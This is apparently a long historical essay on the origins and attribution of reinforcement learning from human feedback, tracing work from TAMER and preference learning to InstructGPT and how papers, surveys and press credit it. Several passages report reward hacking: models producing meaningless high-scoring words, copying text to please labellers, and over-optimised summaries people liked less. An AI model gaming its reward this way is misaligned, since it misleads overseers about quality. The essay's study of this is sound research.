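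This study combined real judges, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning on a system that already wrote fluent sentences, 16 months before OpenAI's first paper on language. Its claim to priority has two weaknesses. First, human judgement was not the only source of the reward. To stop the reward models from memorising 800 examples, the researchers also trained them on 90,000 translations with automatic scores, and drew about 80% of the training batches from these. Second, they measured the final translations only with automatic scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have preferred them.

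### The origin of the KL penalty

Kreutzer and colleagues worried that their translation system would drift towards sentences that the reward model could not score reliably, so they sampled mostly from translations to which the system already assigned high probability. OpenAI later used the KL penalty, which it took from work on music and dialogue, for the same purpose.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed this use of the penalty in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They started with a network that had learned to compose from existing melodies, and rewarded it for following rules of music theory. To keep it from forgetting what it had learned from the melodies, they trained it to maximise

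average reward / c − KL

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. In the notation of InstructGPT's objective, it is

KL = average of log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

where the average is over outputs y of the new policy p, and p₀ is the original policy. Multiplying the whole expression by c gives average reward − c × KL, which is InstructGPT's objective with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues did not claim to have invented this either. They credited it to control theory, citing work by Emanuel Todorov from 2007 and two papers from 2012. Their own system used no human feedback and no reward model.

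The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 0 and the cheerful one 2, and β is 1.

| Share of cheerful answers | Average score | KL | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no training) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
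| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Always giving the cheerful answer earns the highest score from the reward model, but after the penalty it is worse than not training at all. The best policy is the one in the middle row. To find it, multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

share of cheerful answers = 0.1 × e² / (0.1 × e² + 0.9 × e⁰) = 0.739 / 1.639 = 45%

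If β is 0.5, the share rises to 86%. An answer that the original model would never give still has a probability of zero, however high its score, because its new probability is a multiple of its original one.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same approach to conversation. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they recorded conversations between people and chatbots and derived several reward functions from the recordings. They trained new chatbots on the recordings and then had people talk to them. The human feedback was implicit in how people conversed, and the researchers did not fit a reward model to ratings or comparisons.

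### Summaries and the work outside OpenAI

Florian Böhm and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's method in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They fitted a reward model to people's ratings of about 2,500 summaries of news articles, then used that model to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE. The paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first language paper, which describes it as concurrent work. Böhm's paper cites the translation study with the 800 ratings, so some of this research grew out of earlier work separate from OpenAI's.

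| Work | Task | Did the feedback come from people? | Did a reward model learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor*, 2016 | Music | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Translation | No, from distorted BLEU scores | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, April 2018 | Translating eBay titles | Yes, from stars and searches | From the stars, without success |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2018 | Translating talks | Yes, from ratings and comparisons | Yes, with added automatic scores |
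| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | Yes, implicitly | No |
| *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019 | News summaries | Yes, from ratings | Yes |

### OpenAI's first attempts

Christiano later recalled that he had planned a language version as soon as the games project was finished, and hoped to complete it in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, a type of network common for text before the transformer replaced it. The results did not look promising enough to scale up.

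Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. By Christiano's account, Irving was more convinced that language was the most important area to study. He wanted to start with human feedback and move on to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other people at OpenAI were developing GPT-2 at the same time.

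Christiano and Radford had the training loop in 2017 but could not get convincing results with it. They succeeded two years later with a much better language model, GPT-2, which Radford had also helped make, although the team and its tools had grown too. If the language model was the missing part, the people who made GPT-2 contributed as much to RLHF for text as the people who worked on the feedback.

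### The 2019 paper

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Irving, Christiano, Radford and Amodei were among the eight authors. For each prompt, a person saw four continuations and picked the best. The reward model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

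P(first is best) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)

If the first continuation scores 2 and the others score 1 each, the chance that a person picks the first is 48%.

The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer, so it had learned a great deal about language before it was trained on human judgements, whereas Christiano's Atari reward model had been trained from scratch.

#### Changing the style of a text

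In two tasks, the model continued passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. About 5,000 human choices were enough to train the model for each task. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained on an automatic measure of how positive a text is, so the human judgements contained information that the automatic measure did not capture.

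The KL penalty helped define the task. The labellers' instructions were about style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they tested an automatic reward without the penalty, the model produced high-scoring but meaningless strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily".

A programming error showed how well the penalty preserves fluency. A change to the code accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still kept the text natural but pushed the model toward the lowest possible score. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model soon came to write only sexually explicit text in fluent English.

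#### Summarising

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

The model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which just took the first three sentences of the text. Copied sentences are usually true, and checking for copying is quick, so labellers in a hurry may have used it as a shortcut, which the reward model then learned. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that what the labellers evaluated did not match the quality they wanted. They blamed poor data quality, which was hard to control because labellers were judging the model's output while it trained.

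Ziegler and colleagues also ran into a problem that TAMER's and COACH's creators had described years earlier. At first, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the labellers got used to the improving model. The team then had labellers choose the best of several options instead. The 2019 paper presents the drift as a practical observation and cites neither group.

### Better labels in 2020

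Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. The team fixed the summaries in its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

Many of their changes were to how they worked with labellers. They collected judgements in large batches between training runs, which left time to check the judgements. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons in one test, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In 2019, labellers had picked the same Reddit summary as a researcher only 38% of the time, but they were choosing from four summaries rather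 than two, which makes agreement harder.

Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The larger feedback model did better still, though about a third of its lead over an imitating model of the same size came from its summaries being longer. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the most informative comparison, which was with a model trained on an equal amount of carefully written human summaries.

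They tested the KL penalty by training policies with different values of β. As they weakened the penalty, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward model kept scoring them higher. Eventually, the higher a summary scored, the less people liked it. They set β to 0.05 for the main models.

### From summaries to instructions

Some members of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe came to lead. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over the team. Lowe and Leike led the InstructGPT project.

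Summarisation made up only about 4% of the requests in InstructGPT's comparison data. The rest included writing stories, brainstorming, answering questions and rewriting text. Most of the requests came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to recognise sensitive content. They used about 13,000 prompts with written answers for the first training step, 33,000 with rankings for the reward model and 31,000 with no human labels for reinforcement learning. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so the 33,000 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers.

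In the most famous result, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the information provided, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

These figures overstate what reinforcement learning added, because GPT-3 had received no training in following instructions and InstructGPT had also learned from written answers. A fairer test of the reinforcement learning step compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning step took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

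#### What was new in InstructGPT

The three papers are easier to compare side by side:

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Style and summaries | Summaries | Instructions of many kinds |
| Largest model trained with feedback | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Human judgements | 5,000 to 60,000 choices among four texts per task | 64,832 comparisons of two | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
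| Usual starting point | GPT-2, adapted to books for the style tasks | Model trained on human summaries | Model trained on written answers |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | PPO | PPO, plus some ordinary language training |
| Penalty | KL | KL | KL |

The last addition to the algorithm answered a side effect. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text, which added one term to the objective:

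γ × average of log p(text)

Here γ sets the weight of the ordinary text. Adding this text removed most of the losses, which a stronger KL penalty had not done, but it made little difference to how much labellers liked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also made training on rankings more efficient by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

The InstructGPT team took almost everything else from Stiennon and colleagues, including the comparison formula, the PPO step and the way of working with labellers. They call their work "a direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks, which seems accurate. Their achievement was to show that one reward model could cover the whole variety of customer requests, which nobody could have inferred from work on summarizing Reddit posts.

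#### Whether the algorithm dates from 2019

Some people date RLHF to Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper because it already had the algorithm that made InstructGPT work. They are right about the central objective. Apart from the γ term, the 2022 InstructGPT paper uses the same formula, with a reward model learned from human choices, a KL penalty and PPO. Ziegler and colleagues described their contribution as extending earlier reward learning "with pretrained models and KL regularization".

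The 2019 date is less convincing for the individual parts. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty on sequences in 2016, OpenAI published PPO in 2017, and Kreutzer and colleagues trained a text generator on a learned model of human judgements in 2018. The combination of these parts, applied to a general language model, first appeared in 2019.

The complete recipe came after 2019. Ziegler and colleagues tried starting from a model trained on human summaries, but their labellers preferred the version without that training, probably because that version copied more of the source text. Starting from human examples became standard with the 2020 paper. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with comparisons in games in 2018.

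Practice has also changed since 2022. Direct preference optimization, for example, starts from the same objective but does without PPO and a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it from the formula for the best policy in the two-answer example above. Ziegler and colleagues gave that formula in 2019 and used it to check how close PPO came to the best possible result.

### What the papers cite

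The 2017 paper acknowledged both Akrour's group and TAMER. The three OpenAI papers on language cite a different set of earlier works:

| Earlier work | Ziegler, 2019 | Stiennon, 2020 | Ouyang, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER and COACH | No | No | No |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning, 2011–2014 | No | No | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, simulated ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
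| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, translated talks | Yes | No | No |
| *Sequence Tutor* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

References to TAMER and early preference-based reinforcement learning disappeared abruptly in the first language paper. Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history" of learning reward models from people, but give no references for it before 2017. They must have known about the earlier work, since Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written both this paper and the 2017 game-clip paper. They were probably following the ordinary academic habit of citing the work they directly built on and leaving readers to follow its references further back. They were also writing for people who work on language, and gave much more space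 to earlier research in that field. The closest they came to the older tradition was citing a 2019 paper on "preference-based" summarising by Yang Gao and colleagues.

The translation researchers kept citing the earlier work for longer. Kreutzer and colleagues' study of translated talks cites TAMER, COACH and the 2017 paper together as earlier work on learning from human feedback. OpenAI cited that study, the nearest precursor in translation, in 2019, but its two later papers instead cite the eBay study, in which the reward model failed. They also add a 2016 translation paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues as an example of human feedback, although that system learned from automatic scores.

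Credit for the KL penalty disappeared in a similar way. Ziegler and colleagues attribute it to both papers by Jaques and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues cite only the dialogue paper for it, and list *Sequence Tutor* among works that use automatic rewards. Ouyang and colleagues cite the dialogue paper as an example of human feedback in conversation, but credit the penalty only by saying that they follow Stiennon and colleagues.

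Stiennon and colleagues also traced the reward model to a different source, "learning to rank", the study of how a search engine can learn from people's judgements or clicks which results to show first. The papers they cite go back to 1989, long before TAMER. This is a reasonable source for the reward model alone, because a ranking system also learns a score from human judgements. But a search engine only sorts existing pages and does not train a policy to produce new ones, and training a policy is the step that Knox, Stone and Akrour's group had worked on.

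By 2022, accounts of RLHF's history had become very short. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and cite the 2017 paper and its 2018 sequel. Someone who learned about RLHF from the InstructGPT paper would have to open the 2017 paper to find the older work.

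## What the name covers, and how surveys and textbooks date the origin

Much of the disagreement over who came first is about what the name covers. Ouyang and colleagues called their method RLHF and traced it to the 2017 paper, which did not use that name. Other researchers had combined "reinforcement learning" and "human feedback" in titles since at least 2011, though they did not always mean the same thing.

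### The words before the acronym

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) has the modern term in its title except for one word, "with" instead of "from", but its method differs more. Mountain Car already has a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of a hill. Knox, Setapen and Stone kept that reward as the definition of success and used the trainer's approval only to speed up learning.

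The agent predicted the trainer's approval, as a TAMER agent does, and used the prediction in one of two ways. It could add the prediction to the task's reward:

new reward = task reward + w × predicted approval

Or it could leave the reward alone and let the prediction influence only its choice of action:

score of an action = expected future task reward + w × predicted approval

The weight w rises when a trainer has recently given feedback in similar situations and fades after the trainer stops. The first formula adds up all expected future approval, while the second counts only the approval expected for the agent's next action.

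Two of the authors acted as trainers for ten episodes of each 500-episode run. The second method beat an agent that learned from the task's reward alone, whether the training came at the start of the run or later. The first method did worse than that agent, though not always by a clear margin. It improved during training, but its performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 more to recover. This was probably an early sign of a problem Knox and Stone described the next year, the trouble with adding up generous praise.

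Wirth and colleagues classify such work as learning with advice rather than preference-based reinforcement learning, because the main source of feedback is still the task's numerical reward. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues leaves it out for a similar reason, so both surveys exclude the method that carried this early title. Knox and Stone had already published a version in 2010, in which a person trained an agent and then stopped giving feedback, and a reinforcement learning algorithm took over with help from the finished model of that person's approval. If a method still counts when the task supplies part of the reward, the combination of a learned model of human approval with reinforcement learning dates from 2010, a year before the first papers on learning from preferences.

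The wording of later titles followed the method fairly closely. Knox and Stone's July 2011 workshop paper, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, presented the feedback as an addition. Their 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* still combined human reward with the task's own reward. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task and its reward.) But their *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, from the same year, dropped the task's reward and ran reinforcement learning on predicted human reward alone. That title is also one word away from the modern term, and this time the method is nearly as close to the modern one.

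The exact phrase was in print by July 2017, when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to ratings of translations. In February 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the paper that gave COACH a deep network, described TAMER as an approach to "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Neither paper used the phrase as the fixed name of a method. The 2019 paper called the field "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning".

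OpenAI's researchers at first used the word "preferences" rather than "feedback". Their 2017 and 2019 paper titles both end in "from Human Preferences", and Lambert notes that people regularly called the method reinforcement learning from human preferences in its early days. The researchers switched to "human feedback" in the title of their 2020 paper on summaries. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, refers to "RL fine-tuning with human feedback".

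Kaufmann and colleagues write that researchers coined the term RLHF later, as an alternative to preference-based reinforcement learning. The earliest paper they cite for it is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021), from the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both co-written the 2017 paper, also co-wrote this one. Its abstract refers to "preference modeling", not RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same people, followed four months later, with the full phrase in its title and the acronym in its abstract. The InstructGPT paper appeared between the two.

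Kaufmann and colleagues add that the term at first meant learning from relative feedback, such as comparisons. This may be true of the acronym, but Nguyen and colleagues used the full phrase for learning from ratings, as did the 2019 paper in its description of TAMER.

The change from "preferences" to "feedback" probably affected who got credit. Readers who look up reinforcement learning from preferences will soon find the groups that worked on it in 2011, but those who look up human feedback are more likely to find Knox, Stone and the COACH papers, which had used the word "feedback" for years.

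### Broad and narrow definitions

Kaufmann and colleagues apply the name RLHF very broadly, to any approach that uses human feedback to define a reinforcement learning agent's objective. The feedback can be comparisons, ratings, corrections, advice about actions, ordinary language or reactions not meant as feedback. Under this definition, preference-based reinforcement learning is the part of RLHF that uses comparisons and rankings. What Christiano called semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016 is the part that uses approval or ratings of some of the agent's behaviour.

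They present this as their own reading of current usage, which is inconsistent. For instance, they point out that in 2020 Jeon and colleagues limited the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" to methods that learn a policy directly from preferences. Under that definition, the Paris group's method would not belong to the field the group helped start, because the method learned a utility function first.

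A narrow definition, closer to what many people who train language models mean, requires a reward model fitted to human judgements and a policy gradient method, such as PPO, that trains the policy to score well on that model.

TAMER meets the broad definition if picking the action with the highest predicted approval counts as reinforcement learning. Its creators denied that it did in 2008, but by 2014 they accepted it as a special case. TAMER fails the narrow definition because it has no separate policy to train. COACH easily meets the broad definition but fails the narrow one because it trains a policy with a policy gradient but has no reward model.

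Even the 2013 version of the Paris group's method falls outside the narrow definition, because it uses policy iteration, which is not a policy gradient method. This seems a poor reason to deny the group credit, since Christiano and colleagues took their policy gradient algorithms from other researchers. If the definition included any reinforcement learning algorithm, the date of origin would move from 2017 to 2012, the year of Knox and Stone's work.

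#### Fine-tuning on highly rated samples

Some developers ask people to rate a model's answers, keep the best ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. The resulting models are easy to mistake for ones trained with RLHF. In one discussion on an AI safety forum, a participant cited the odd behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 as evidence of what RLHF does, and another replied that OpenAI had made that model by supervised fine-tuning on good examples.

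The two methods are closer than their names suggest. For every answer y that the model writes to a prompt x, a basic policy gradient method changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × r × ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x)

This is the COACH formula with the answer's reward, r, in place of the trainer's signal. Fine-tuning on an answer makes the same change with r set to 1.

If the model writes 100 answers and people keep the best ten, the first step of fine-tuning on those ten changes the model in the same direction as a policy gradient method that gives a reward of 1 to each kept answer and 0 to the rest, though the steps may differ in size. After that, fine-tuning keeps imitating the original ten, while the policy gradient method has the changed model write new answers and scores those. The policy gradient method can also use negative values to make bad answers less likely.

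Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is arguably RLHF under the broad definition, because people's ratings decide what the model learns, but it isn't RLHF under the narrow one. Lambert's book includes a similar method, rejection sampling, among its core training techniques. In rejection sampling, a reward model picks the answers to imitate, so the method meets one of the narrow definition's two requirements but not the other.

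In an online exchange about whether the R in RLHF stands for "reinforcement" or "reward", a participant found 564 Google results for the acronym with "reinforcement" and none with "reward". But there was also an argument for "reward", which was that the difficult part is turning people's judgements into an objective, and that maximising the objective need not involve reinforcement learning. This argument would give TAMER a stronger claim to credit, since the usual objection to TAMER is that it left out reinforcement learning.

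#### How the requirements change the date

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition between the two extremes. It defines RLHF as the combination of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy, and doesn't require comparisons or text. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes RLHF as using reinforcement learning to optimise a language model with human feedback. Taken literally, that excludes the 2017 paper, which had no language model.

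| If RLHF requires | Best candidate for first | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from people's rewards | Isbell and colleagues, Cobot | 2001 |
| A learned model of human judgement as the only objective | Knox and Stone, TAMER | 2008 |
| Comparisons instead of ratings | Akrour and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | 2011 |
| A reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a learned model of human judgement | Knox and Stone | 2012 |
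| A policy gradient method and a reward model | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 |
| A general language model as the policy | Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 |
| A language model that first imitates human examples, then learns from comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 |

No row is the correct one. OpenAI invented RLHF if the definition includes every feature of InstructGPT, but if it requires only human rewards, the origin is Cobot, which few people have in mind when they use the term. The middle rows are more useful because each adds something that a later system needed and an earlier one lacked.

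### Where surveys and textbooks start

#### Two papers from 2011

Kaufmann and colleagues write that RLHF "in its modern guise" began with the preference-based methods that Akrour's and Cheng's groups introduced independently in 2011. Under their own broad definition, RLHF should have begun earlier, so the 2011 date depends on the word "modern". They mention TAMER and Cobot as early methods that learn directly from human rewards, and contrast these with the more indirect methods their survey covers. This contrast fits Cobot, but it fits TAMER less well because TAMER learned a model of its trainer.

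Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, so the survey names his own work as one of the two origins. That doesn't make the claim wrong, and the survey gives equal credit to a rival group, Akrour's. But outside support is stronger for Akrour's group, since Christiano and colleagues credited their basic approach to it and not to Hüllermeier's.

Anyone who took the survey's inclusion criteria as a definition of RLHF would date it to 2017, six years later than the survey does. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on methods in which feedback trains a reward model, people give that feedback while the agent is learning, and the agent does not have to stop and wait for it. Cheng's method had no reward model, and Akrour's robot had to wait for a person to judge each demonstration before it practiced again. The 2017 system was the first of the three to meet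 all the criteria. Kaufmann and colleagues have good practical reasons for these criteria and mostly leave work from before 2017 to the older survey by Wirth and colleagues.

#### Lambert's textbook

Lambert's history opens with TAMER as "one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF". It calls the 2017 paper the primary reference and refers to it as "introducing RLHF". It wrongly places COACH "concurrently or soon after" TAMER, though the book's bibliography gives the correct year, 2017. A print edition came out in July 2026, and Lambert continues to correct the web version, but that error was still there on 29 November 2026.

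Researchers were still developing methods based on human ratings when OpenAI and DeepMind took up comparisons, but the mistake makes that work look like an early phase that ended long before 2017.

A more serious gap is the work on preferences by Akrour, Cheng and Wilson. The part of the chapter that runs up to 2018 is titled "RL on Preferences", but it doesn't discuss their work, and the two earliest methods it describes, TAMER and COACH, learned from ratings. The chapter does refer readers to a survey for further research on preferences. Still, leaving out this work makes the 2017 paper seem to have introduced comparisons as well as deep networks.

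Lambert describes the chapter, "A Tiny History of RLHF", as a starting point that deliberately concentrates on recent work leading to ChatGPT. The account does not favour Lambert's own research, since Lambert came to the subject by building an RLHF team after ChatGPT's release. The omissions probably arose because someone who starts from ChatGPT and follows the references backwards reaches the 2017 paper quickly and has to make a special effort to go further.

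#### Economics, philosophy and control theory

Lambert's earlier paper with Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), begins its account of measuring what people want with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, more than three centuries before TAMER. This French textbook advised readers to consider how probable a good or bad outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be. The paper then turns to Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on probability and preference, and the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s, which supplied much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

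Without trying to settle who was first, they argue that RLHF inherited assumptions from these fields that may not hold for it. Engineers who control a physical system usually have a clear measure of success, such as using the least energy, that stays the same while they work. People's preferences change with experience, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them. A reward model compresses the preferences of many people into a single number, and the algorithm that maximises this number comes from a tradition in which such numbers were reliable.

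This account is useful as criticism, and the trainers whose standards rose as the agents improved are a good example of the problem. It is much looser as a history of who influenced whom, because some of its links are continuous technical developments and others are only conceptual. Nothing suggests that Knox and Stone, or Christiano and colleagues, took their methods from the *Port-Royal Logic*. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick cite only two sources for early RLHF itself, the 2017 paper and a survey by Wirth and colleagues from the same year.

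They do identify a nearer relative in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour and is closely related to learning a reward model. They find little mention of it in writing on RLHF, though the 2017 paper is an exception.

#### Revealed preference

Casper and colleagues also trace RLHF to economics, specifically to revealed preference theory, which holds that one can learn about people's goals from their behaviour. They name Knox and Stone's 2008 paper among the early uses of the theory in machine learning, and say that Christiano and colleagues "popularized" today's standard methodology in 2017. "Popularized" is more accurate than "introducing", and it is compatible with what Christiano and colleagues wrote themselves.

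It is harder to argue that TAMER descends from economics. Economists who study revealed preference observe what people choose for themselves, whereas TAMER's trainers pressed keys to judge what an agent had done. Knox and colleagues described TAMER as a form of shaping, a term from animal training. Revealed preference better describes inverse reinforcement learning, and perhaps systems that learn from clicks.

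The two accounts that begin in economics are also not independent, since Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote both. But self-interest does not explain what Casper and colleagues chose to mention, because their summary of the method's origins leaves out a 2017 study by one of their co-authors, Dorsa Sadigh, on learning driving preferences from comparisons.

#### Accounts that start with language models

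Some accounts for general readers acknowledge earlier uses of human feedback in reinforcement learning, but say that today's algorithm comes from OpenAI's 2019 paper on continuing and summarising text. They are right about the central objective, but people can easily shorten this account to the claim that OpenAI invented RLHF in 2019.

The 2019 paper that extended COACH to Minecraft describes the work by Christiano and colleagues as "TAMER-inspired", which is not how Christiano's group described it. Michael Littman co-wrote both the Minecraft paper and the original COACH paper, and TAMER was the obvious point of reference for researchers who had spent years comparing it with COACH.

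### What citation counts cannot settle

Citation counts are not a neutral way to choose between these accounts, because they reflect later authors' citation habits. A paper on chatbots that cites InstructGPT and the 2017 paper adds nothing to the counts of TAMER or Akrour's papers, although the 2017 paper cites both. Such omissions have a large effect on the counts because far more people now write about language models than ever wrote about robots learning from preferences.

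Citation counts also depend on which paper an author picks. Casper and colleagues cite the 2008 paper for TAMER, while Kaufmann and colleagues cite the 2009 one, so citations for the same idea are split between two papers. Akrour's method is spread over papers from 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2014. The 2017 work has one main paper, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that authors often cite it as a seminal reference for RLHF even though it uses the older term.

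## How laboratories, participants and the press tell the story

Most people who have heard of RLHF have never read a paper about it. They learn about its origin from company announcements, speakers' biographies and news stories, which rarely give it more than a sentence.

### The announcements of June 2017

DeepMind and OpenAI announced their joint paper a day apart. DeepMind's announcement came first, on 12 June 2017. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) presented "the first results from our collaboration" and named all six of the paper's authors, along with their employers. They recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as background but did not mention any earlier research on learning from human feedback.

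They explained that the system "departs from classic RL systems" because the agent learns from a reward predictor rather than from rewards it collects in its environment. This is accurate, since classic reinforcement learning has no reward predictor. But a reader who has never heard of TAMER or Akrour's group will probably conclude that the predictor was new.

Two other claims in the announcement go further than the technical record. Leike and colleagues wrote that the work showed "critical first steps" towards systems that non-experts can teach and that need little feedback. Four people with no background in computer science had trained Tetris agents with TAMER nine years earlier, and Akrour's group had been trying to reduce the number of judgements since 2011. The DeepMind authors also wrote that 30 minutes of a non-expert's feedback is sometimes enough. They gave the backflip as an example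 of what the system could learn, but the paper's authors judged the backflips themselves.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about earlier work in its announcement. Systems that learn from human feedback "have been explored before", wrote Amodei and colleagues, "but we've scaled up the approach" to much more complicated tasks. The paper divides credit the same way. Each word of "have been explored before" has a link, but the text doesn't name any of the earlier researchers, so readers had to click to find out who they were. The announcement also omits one of the paper's authors, Tom Brown. It names the three DeepMind authors as collaborators and lists its own writers as Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, who was not an author of the paper.

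The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, described "a new algorithm" and "a new method". Both phrases are true, because the algorithm was new even though the approach was not. The reporter quoted the announcement on the system's dependence on the evaluator's intuition but left out the sentence acknowledging earlier systems.

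The only researcher in The Register's story is Amodei, who gave an interview. According to the story, the method could be useful for tasks with rewards that are hard to quantify, such as writing or providing tech support. OpenAI published its first paper on training language models this way 27 months later. The story is therefore good evidence that people at OpenAI were already publicly discussing language in 2017, although Christiano's essay on a question-answering program is older.

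Army Technology, a trade publication, reported on Deep TAMER before its conference presentation in 2018 and traced the idea to Peter Stone and his former doctoral student Brad Knox. It said TAMER first introduced "the concept", meaning a person giving live feedback to a robot or program. That is wrong, because users were already rewarding Cobot in 2001, and Stone co-wrote the paper about it. The article also leaves out the work by OpenAI and DeepMind, which predated Deep TAMER. Both reporters seem to have relied on one team's account of its own history.

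### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, told developers that InstructGPT models were now the default in the service they used to access OpenAI's language models. Lowe and Leike described RLHF both as "an existing technique" and as "a method we helped pioneer". Both descriptions fit the record, and "helped" implies that other people contributed too.

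The announcement gives little idea of who those people were. It has 20 references, and the oldest is the 2017 paper. Lowe and Leike cite that paper, the 2020 paper on summaries and a 2021 paper on summarising books as examples of OpenAI's earlier alignment research. They do not cite the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which already contained InstructGPT's central formula. They also do not mention DeepMind, although three of the 2017 paper's six authors had worked there. Leike was one of the three and had since moved to OpenAI, so he could accurately call the 2017 paper "our earlier alignment research", but it was only partly OpenAI's work.

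Accounts of who created RLHF seldom mention the people whose judgements supply the reward. The ChatGPT announcement mentions "AI trainers" when describing the method, but not in the acknowledgements. Lowe and Leike did thank their labellers, writing that the project would not have been possible without them.

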